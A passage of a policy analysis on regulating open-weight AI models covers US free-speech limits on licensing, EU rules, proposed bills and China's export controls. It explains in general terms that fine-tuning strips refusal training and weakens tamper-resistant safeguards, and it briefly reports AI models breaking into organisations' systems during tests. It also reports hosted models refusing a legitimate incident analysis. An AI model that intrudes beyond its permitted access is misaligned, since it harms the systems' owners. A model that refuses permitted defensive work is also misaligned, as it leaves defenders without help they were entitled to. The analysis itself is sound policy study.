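Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would still have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. If it had blocked Beam, Reflection AI's open-weight model, because of the model's knowledge of pathogens, it would have had to explain how that reduced the harm when people could already download four models with about as much of this knowledge. Marginal risk would then be part of a constitutional test as well as a policy question. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

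### A licence that could survive a challenge

Vagle proposes that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the main procedural protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to go to court and prove that it could ban a film. The censor could delay the film only for a short, fixed period before the court ruled, and the court had to rule promptly. Other rulings require narrow and definite licensing criteria, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

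A law restricting the release of weights would have to name the dangerous abilities and say how the government measures them. An agency would have a deadline to approve a release or go to court, where it would have to present its evidence. The judge could examine sensitive test results in private and briefly extend the ban while considering them.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic had almost none of these features, since it included no reasons and ended before any judge ruled on it.

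The deadline would be difficult to set. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, so an agency with 30 days could not run a comparable test after receiving an application. The developer would have to give the agency the model before applying, or the law would have to allow more time. A longer deadline would make the scheme harder to defend.

Putting the burden of proof on the government is a larger concession. If neither side can establish whether a model is dangerous, the *Freedman* rules let the developer publish, whereas an ordinary hazardous-material rule would not. Courts have required fewer procedural safeguards when a licence does not depend on what the speaker says, so a law aimed only at what models do might not need all of them. But if Congress left them out and a court later decided that weights were speech, the whole scheme could fail.

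### The European Union

The European Union has no comparable line of cases on code. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and scientific research, but legislators may limit both if the limits are necessary and proportionate. If a developer challenged a ban on publishing weights, the court would weigh the danger of publication against the ban's harm to research, users and business, so the outcome would depend much less on whether weights counted as speech.

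The Dutch government required an export licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, even though the paper was clearly speech. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, and can fine the company if it refuses.

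## Should open-weight release be restricted, and can it be?

Even if courts allow a government to license the publication of weights, officials still have to decide which releases to stop and how to enforce the decision. A developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them, so a mistaken release is permanent. But open weights make AI cheaper, let outsiders study it, and keep working when a foreign government cuts off a hosted service. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, where an American ban would have no force.

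### Why nobody can undo a release

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, it could have changed the safeguards, closed accounts or cancelled the publication. It has no such control over the copies people have downloaded since. OpenAI left itself more time in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. Commey counts 264 days between GPT-2's announcement and the publication of its largest version.

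A developer of ordinary software can fix a dangerous flaw with an update, which most users will install because they want the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous abilities will keep the old one.

Users can also make a model more capable after its release by fine-tuning it, connecting it to other programs or giving it more computing time for each task. People who test a model before release therefore have to predict what strangers will achieve with it over several years. In some cases the danger may fade sooner. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix those flaws, but a model's help with growing a virus would not go out of date in the same way.

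### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Developers later teach it to refuse dangerous requests, using far fewer examples. This refusal training changes how the model behaves but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so someone who has the weights can undo the refusal training with a little more training. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), existing safeguards seldom survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

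Only one person has to remove an open-weight model's refusals and share the altered copy. The refusals can still stop a casual user who downloads the official version, but the protection is weak if the altered copy is on the same website.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can at least test how harmful others could make the model. OpenAI did this in 2025 by fine-tuning its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for harmful tasks and evaluating the result. Testing the official version alone would show only how the model behaves when users don't modify it.

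### Safeguards that might survive fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove by simulating attacks during training. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published one such method in 2024, but later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attacker's training settings could defeat it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out text on dual-use biology and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against users who cannot find the right documents themselves.

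Filtering also removes the knowledge for every user. Anthropic calls it a blunt instrument, because a developer who wanted one version for vetted virologists and another for the public would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic to avoid the need for two models.

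A method called GRAM adds a small group of extra artificial neurons, called a module, to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. Training on virology text changes the virology module more often than it changes the rest of the network. The developer can later delete the module, and with it most of what the model learned from that text. Modules for four subjects give 2^4 = 16 possible versions from a single training run, because the developer can keep or delete each subject's module separately.

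The researchers tested this on an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. They compared each version with an ordinary model trained on all of this text. A score of 0.5 means that a version predicts a kind of text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

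Deleting a module lowered the score on its subject nearly as much as never training on that subject, while general ability stayed close to that of the ordinary model. The deletion also held up well against hostile fine-tuning. When another method tried to erase knowledge from a finished model, fine-tuning brought the score almost back to the ordinary model's level. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did, which is useful because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

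A developer could use GRAM to publish the general model and keep the sensitive modules for vetted customers of its hosted service. But Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in a commercial model. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether a model could help someone in a laboratory, and they have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Larger models lost a bigger share of the deleted ability, but after the deletion they were still better at it than smaller ones.

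Dangerous capabilities are probably harder to remove from a model in hacking than in virology. A model needs little virology to write a website, but much of the skill needed to find security holes is ordinary programming skill, which customers pay for. Removing enough of it to make the model safe might leave the developer with nothing to sell. Removal methods also protect only against models whose developers choose to use them.

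### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 caused alarm in Washington before anyone could download it. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its announcement, it overtook Claude Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to top a well-known ranking for building web pages. News reports then suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

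On 24 July a group of technology companies published a joint letter against such a ban. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter, begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose work now supports most of the internet and much of the American government's computing. The signatories also asked policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft, and to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* lists Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM and the model host Hugging Face among the signatories and says OpenAI joined a few days later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

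Many of the signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia and Dell sell the machines that run them, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face distributes the files. They may still be right about the benefits. Their comparison with open-source software is weaker on safety, because nearly everyone wants a fix for a flaw in open-source code, but a criminal has no reason to accept a fix to a model.

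Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot AI published the weights. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and he wrote that the company had never asked for one. In the statement, published by Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also explained why a ban on business use would address neither of his main worries. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression, which it could do with a model it trained in secret and never published. He also fears misuse by attackers, who are unlikely to be law-abiding American companies.

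He agreed with the signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks tests should settle such questions, which is one reason he wants them to be mandatory.

His proposal would be stricter for open models than it sounds. A closed model that can explain how to make a pathogen could pass, because its developer screens requests on its own servers. The same model would fail if its developer wanted to publish the weights, since a realistic test would have to assume that somebody will remove the refusals. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) denies that open-weight systems are inherently less secure and warns that rules that penalise them would favour closed systems and leave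 other countries to lead in open ones. This is a fair objection to a test that counts openness itself as a danger, but a poor one to a test that fails an open model because strangers can make it help with a weapon.

The other weakness in Amodei's plan is that a test in the United States would not have stopped Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3. He accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks agreement on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from an attack. Until then, he relies on chip controls, which he expects to hold back Chinese models of every kind. An article in Just Security, however, argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers all over the world now improve models that anyone can download.

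### The case for openness

Open weights limit what the owners of closed models can charge. A customer who dislikes the price of a hosted service can download a competing open-weight model, or pay any of several companies to run it. In 2024 Meta reported that its open-weight Llama 3.1 cost about half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some open-weight models need little hardware; the smaller version of gpt-oss runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. A school or a small company can adapt such a model without asking anyone, and the developer cannot retire the version it depends on.

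The shutdown of Fable 5 in June turned the debate over open weights into an argument about sovereignty, because a downloaded model would have kept running. An article in Lawfare notes that two days after the shutdown order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. The article treats the release as a response to American policy, though the city must have started work earlier. The American government wants the same protection for itself. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security tells agencies to ensure that no vendor can unilaterally disable their systems, and lets them adapt open-source models if ordinary commercial access is inadequate.

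Adopting open-weight models may replace one dependence with another. A second article in Lawfare compares Chinese open-weight models to the cheap telephone networks that Chinese companies built in poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to recover its bargaining position. In the article's view, free weights serve the same purpose as subsidised equipment, because a country that adopts them will need the rest of the supplier's technology. The comparison is only partly right, because a downloaded model works for as long as its user has suitable chips, while a telephone exchange fails without spare parts. But the model becomes outdated, and the user depends on the developer for the next version.

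Open weights let researchers examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments, which a hosted service rarely allows. Much of the evidence that safeguards fail comes from people who had the weights, including the finding that small changes could defeat the 2024 method. If only developers could run such tests, the public would have to take their word for the results. A government could require developers to give approved researchers access, but whoever chose the researchers might leave out a company's critics.

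Open weights have also helped defenders in an emergency. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried hosted commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then finished the job by running the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also avoided sending evidence about the break-in to another company. Commey, who recounts this, points out that nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Hosted providers could create an emergency service for verified security teams, but Hugging Face needed a model immediately, and the open-weight one was available.

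The example also makes it harder to separate useful models from dangerous ones. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it understood attacks, and it was then among the strongest open-weight models for hacking. Most benefits of openness, however, such as cheap translation or private handling of medical records, do not require a model that can break into a network.

### Who does withholding delay?

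R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Commey models this question mathematically, using three groups (sophisticated adversaries, defenders and opportunists) that differ in how quickly they can find a substitute for a withheld model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Commey's starting value |
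|---|---|---|
| λS | How fast adversaries find a substitute | 0.95 a year, an average wait of 1.05 years |
| λD | How fast defenders find one | 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years |
| ρ | How heavily the future is discounted | 0.35 a year |
| δ | Share of opportunists' misuse that removable safeguards deter | 62% |
| f | Share of defensive work that the same safeguards hinder | 13% |
| I | One-time cost of a release that nobody can recall | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |

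Some members of each group would have found a substitute anyway, so a release adds something only for the others. If q is how useful the model is to a group, the expected gain after t years is

gain = q × e^(−λt).

With q = 1 and the starting values, a release adds e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries after one year, e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 for defenders, and almost 1 for opportunists, whose λ is close to zero. Withholding a model therefore delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries whenever λS is greater than λD and the model is equally useful to both.

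Whether withholding does more good than harm also depends on what each group would do with the model. In the simplest version of the theory, there is a critical speed of substitution:

λ* = ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

θ is the net loss from releasing the model if adversaries had no other way to get it, divided by the total harm they would do if they had it from the first day. Withholding the model is better if adversaries find substitutes more slowly than the rate λ*, and release is better if they find them faster.

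Suppose the net loss is 60% of the harm. Then

λ* = 0.35 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 0.525 a year,

so withholding pays only if adversaries would need more than 1 ÷ 0.525 ≈ 1.9 years on average. Commey's adversaries need 1.05 years, so the developer should publish. If the net loss is 80% of the harm, λ* rises to 1.4 a year, or an average of about eight and a half months, and the same adversaries are now slow enough to make withholding worthwhile. At 100% or more, release is never better, however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

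Commey also compares four policies in a fuller version. With the starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish it with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control and then by publication with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, publication with safeguards is best in 43.6%, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. For example, permanent control is best in 7.7% of cases when the range of values is narrow and in 32.3% when it is wide.

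Several assumptions make release look better than it may be. Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunists' misuse, but the figure could be much lower if somebody posts a copy with the safeguards removed. Commey also assumes that defenders under restricted access wait an average of 1.43 years for a substitute. That may be realistic for a model like Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use. Unless the provider refuses the work, as happened to Hugging Face, the figure is much too high for a closed model on general sale, because a volunteer can open an account the same day.

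The theory also fits biological attacks poorly if defence depends more on manufacturing vaccines than on using a model. Giving the model to more defenders would then prevent little harm, and a single attack could outweigh years of benefits. In the formula, θ would approach or exceed 100%, so how quickly adversaries find substitutes would hardly matter.

Other assumptions could bias the result either way. Commey treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, but if a Chinese company publishes an equally good model, adversaries and defenders get it on the same day. An American developer who withheld a model until then would have delayed both groups equally. Commey also assumes that adversaries have the same chance of success in the first month as in the twelfth. A thief might succeed in the first month, but a rival that has to train its own model needs a minimum amount of time. Commey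 himself says the most consequential part of the structure is the assumption that more open policies always bring greater benefits.

The theory is most useful as a list of what a developer or regulator should find out before deciding. Nobody has good estimates of λS or λD. The published lags between closed and open-weight models can't replace them, because they track when models were released, not when a particular group could use them.

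### What a ban could reach

A government could restrict Chinese open-weight models at several points. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking in November what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

| Measure | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on government purchasing | Use by agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
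| A ban on business use | Products that law-abiding companies build on the listed models | Criminals, foreign companies and disguised copies |
| Duties for hosting sites and cloud companies | Easy downloads and rented services inside the country | File-sharing networks, foreign websites and private machines |
| A licence before publication | Releases by domestic developers | Foreign developers and weights already in circulation |
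| Controls on chips and cloud customers | Large training runs and large-scale use | Small models and chips that people already own |

Purchasing rules are the easiest to enforce. In early 2025, for example, several American states and federal agencies barred DeepSeek's app from official devices. Such rules protect the government's own data but do little to keep a capability from attackers.

A ban on business use also has a precedent. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and from updating existing copies there. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so Kaspersky's customers had a reason to switch. A downloaded model works without any contact with its developer, so its users would not have that reason. Inspectors would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. The city of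 Rio de Janeiro has its own model, but Alibaba did most of the expensive training. A company could fine-tune and rename a Chinese model in the same way to hide its origin.

Hosting sites would probably comply with an order to remove a file. This would reduce casual use, since most people will not search for a copy on a file-sharing network. The order would not recover copies people had already made, and officials could find those only by searching private computers. A ban on possession would be much more intrusive than the other measures and would face the strongest free-speech challenge.

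Khawam thinks export controls on published weights depend on choosing the right chokepoint. The file itself cannot be the chokepoint, because export rules exempt it. Hardware is more promising for the largest models. Kimi K3 needs a cluster that few people own, so most users have to rent one, and a cloud company can check who they are and refuse to serve them. Such checks work less well the smaller the model is, and not at all for a model that runs on a laptop.

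Chip controls and limits on bulk querying make it harder for a foreign company to train its next model, but they do nothing about weights that are already public. Requiring a licence before publication would work well against a domestic developer, whose staff, offices and bank accounts are within reach of the courts. But if the United States stopped only its own companies from publishing, it would lose the open-weight models it has the most influence over. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones. A safe alternative would attract ordinary users, but an attacker would still choose whichever model helped most.

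American policy has so far favoured letting AI models spread. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models. A year later, officials were reportedly considering a ban, but it was still hypothetical when Meyers wrote.

### China's policy on open weights

The Chinese government, unlike the US government, can block the release of most leading open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* assumes the Chinese government has this power and concludes that officials have chosen not to use it.

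Chinese developers have strategic reasons to release open-weight models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that China cannot match the American supply of chips, so it tries to compensate by publishing its models and letting programmers around the world improve them. Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's chips are hard to replace partly because so much AI software works best on them, but Chinese companies can adapt a public model to run on other chips.

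But Chinese leaders also worry about losing control. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping praised open source as a historic opportunity and in the same speech called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Nine days earlier, according to The Wire China, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The strictest option was to bar public release.

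On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says that one stated purpose was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day, and the public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

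Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises an explanation of China's draft export controls from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The draft would cover a large model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for ability. It would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and restrict those trained on "important data" whatever their size. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission for open-source release and use abroad.

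At 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 would exceed the size threshold, but the draft does not cover technology that is already public. A successor of the same size would be covered. The ministry promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, and its quick approvals for DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest it does not intend to stop most releases. The most unusual criterion is ranking, which would release a model from control once ten others had overtaken it, even if it was still dangerous. Officials would also need a reliable way to rank models. The Wire China warns that without good measurements of dangerous abilities, a model could pass a badly designed test and then spread worldwide.

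The draft also reverses the American approach of June. Lutnick's order stopped foreigners from using two hosted models, while American export rules exempt published weights. The Chinese draft exempts hosted services, apps and websites, but applies when restricted technology itself goes abroad. The Chinese approach fits the risks better, because a hosted service can cut off a user at any time. It also suits China's commercial interests, since Chinese companies can keep selling access to foreigners while the government decides which weights leave the country.

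*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. If Beijing stopped publishing its best models, foreign governments and companies that built on them would keep the versions they have but get no successors. Open-weight models would also fall further behind closed ones than any American ban on use could push them, at least until developers elsewhere caught up. If China kept publishing, the United States could act only through chips, cloud companies and its own developers.

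## Are there workable categories between software and weapons?

Governments already have rules for things that are both useful and dangerous. Laboratories handle germs at graded levels of containment, aircraft makers need approval for a new design, and manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause. Companies and lawmakers have applied all three ideas to AI. The European Union has also passed a law on general-purpose models, and its strictest duties start at a set amount of training compute.

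An invented model, Heron, shows where the four approaches give different results. An American start-up trained it with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took

6 × 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Heron hacks about as well as Kimi K3, so it is well behind the best closed models. The company could not rule out that Heron would significantly help an amateur make a pathogen. Over the past three years, the company has earned $40 million and spent $400 million on AI. The company could sell access to Heron or publish the weights.

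### Graded hazard levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use to match precautions to the germ being handled. A laboratory at the second level needs little more than trained staff, gloves and a safety cabinet. Staff at the fourth level wear airtight suits or handle germs inside sealed cabinets.

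| Level | Laboratory work | AI model, as Anthropic defined it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but help that is unreliable or no better than a search engine's |
| 3 | Serious diseases that spread through the air, such as tuberculosis | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines or textbooks, or some ability to act autonomously |
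| 4 | Deadly diseases that often have no treatment, such as Ebola | Not yet defined |

Anthropic tests its own models and decides which safety level each has reached. In May 2025 it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level's threshold. ASL-3 required the company to protect the model's weights better and to run programs that screen conversations for help with weapons.

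A microbiologist can look up tuberculosis in a manual that every American laboratory uses, but AI has no equivalent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own scale, with different thresholds, and a developer can ignore all of them.

The ASLs also constrain Anthropic less than they once did, and are now mainly names for sets of safeguards. The original policy committed the company to hold a model back until it had the safeguards for that model's level. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped making that commitment unilaterally, arguing that one company's restraint does little if its rivals carry on. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and lists separately what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

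Heron would be at ASL-3. Its developer could sell access if it screened requests and guarded the weights, but it could not publish the weights, because anyone could then download them and run Heron without the screening. The levels therefore restrict releasing open weights more than selling access, though they contain no rule about openness.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tiers for open weights. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before release, and in high-risk fields only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights, much as researchers apply for access to medical databases. This would let a university study Heron without letting everyone download it. But Meta tried something similar when it gave LLaMA to approved researchers, and the weights were public within a week. Cutting off access after a leak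 at least protects a database's future records, but it doesn't limit the use of a leaked model, which is already complete.

### Staged access

A developer can also release a closed model to one group at a time. Anthropic began doing this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They used the model to search for flaws in their own code and in popular free software. In the next stage, nine weeks later, Fable 5 went on general sale and Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners.

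The developer decides who is trusted and when the next stage begins. The head start mainly helps organisations that can update their software quickly, and it does little against biological misuse.

For an open-weight model, staging can only come before publication. Heron's developer could give software maintainers access to the model for three months before publishing it. The delay would reduce the hacking risk but leave the biological risk almost unchanged.

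### Approval before release

An American aircraft maker must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets safety standards before airlines can fly it. The FAA can also ground aircraft later, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking on that design.

American AI policy began to move in this direction after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after months in which Trump administration officials dismissed the security risks of AI. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

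Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model next. The government's access comes before both the partners' access and the public launch, so the plan resembles Glasswing with the government first in line. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

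Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. It also uses the software approach by directing prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But ten days later, the Commerce Department required export licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a different law.

Officials presented the detailed review framework to leading companies on 4 August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models, though Xinhua adds that the government might review one later if its abilities improved sharply.

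The White House was still keeping the framework secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Companies have reason to treat it as compulsory because the government showed in June that it could take a model off the market.

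The exemption for open weights removes review where a mistake would be hardest to correct. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the tests that version 1.1 would face.

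Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. But testers don't have to rely on the safeguards. They can fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the results. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can get around a closed model's safeguards too, for example by distilling it. His answer understates the difference, since a closed model's provider can close the account of somebody who tries.

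MacCarthy would require every model, including Chinese ones, to pass the review before entering the American market. He thinks this would give China a reason to cooperate on AI risks. The requirement would probably work better on companies such as Alibaba, which want foreign business customers, than on a developer that gives its weights away and earns little in the United States.

Heron would fall outside the framework whether it was open or closed, because its hacking ability is behind the state of the art and the order's threshold does not cover biology.

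### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for a permanent system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Emergency orders, with no binding federal safety standards |
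| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to aircraft certification. Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

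The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public text, although Trahan revised it in November. The July version, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of one would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks, and tell the regulator about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of its weights. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety plan and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

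The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on new findings. The secretary would have to give reasons for the order, state the conditions for lifting it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The June export order would not have met most of these requirements.

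In the July text, releasing weights is an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a model reaches users that requires a new risk assessment. A company that already sold a closed model would have to report on the risks again when it published the weights. It would not need permission to publish, and an emergency order after publication could bind only the developer, not the people who already had copies.

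The same text treats marginal risk unusually, disregarding information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore excuse an answer by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's open-weight model. This would weaken the argument that supported Beam's low rating for biological risk, and would stop each release from raising the baseline for the next. However, another clause counts help with a weapon only if it "is not publicly available", and developers would surely argue that help from a published model is publicly available.

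The SAFE AI Act would require models to be tested before their developers use them internally, as well as before release. Internal use matters because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests. According to the sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, the bill would also impose civil penalties and leave states free to pass stronger laws. It would even allow limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

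Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models kept matching closed models' abilities within four to eight months, the public could download two to four more generations of them by then.

The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model's weights if the Acts' definitions covered that model. Like any domestic licence, they would have much less effect on a Chinese developer.

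Heron took too little compute to count as a frontier model under the July FRONTIER text. Three times the compute would put it just over the threshold, but its developer would have to produce only the public report and the incident reports, because the company is too small for the audit, the safety plan and the verifier requirements. If the MONITOR Act covered Heron, the inconclusive biology test could delay either version, and the start-up would have to persuade the regulator to approve it.

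A testing regime also needs enough testers. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier federal proposal and concluded that the proposed review would be binding only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It added that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX supports the concern about independence. However, a government agency would struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay.

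### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without requiring approval for each one. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach.

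The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties if the licence is free and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Heron is above the threshold, so its developer would have the strict duties for both versions. Those duties would be harder to meet with open weights, because the developer would have to reduce the risk from Heron's knowledge of pathogens without being able to screen requests. It might have to remove that knowledge before publication or not publish the model in Europe. The Act applies to both Chinese and American companies that offer models in the EU.

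People who modify a model usually stay outside these rules. The guidelines generally treat somebody as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. For Heron that would be

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

This spares a school that adapts the model, but it also spares a person who removes the model's refusals, because removing them takes a tiny fraction of the amount. The original developer therefore has to plan for what such people will do.

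### Product liability

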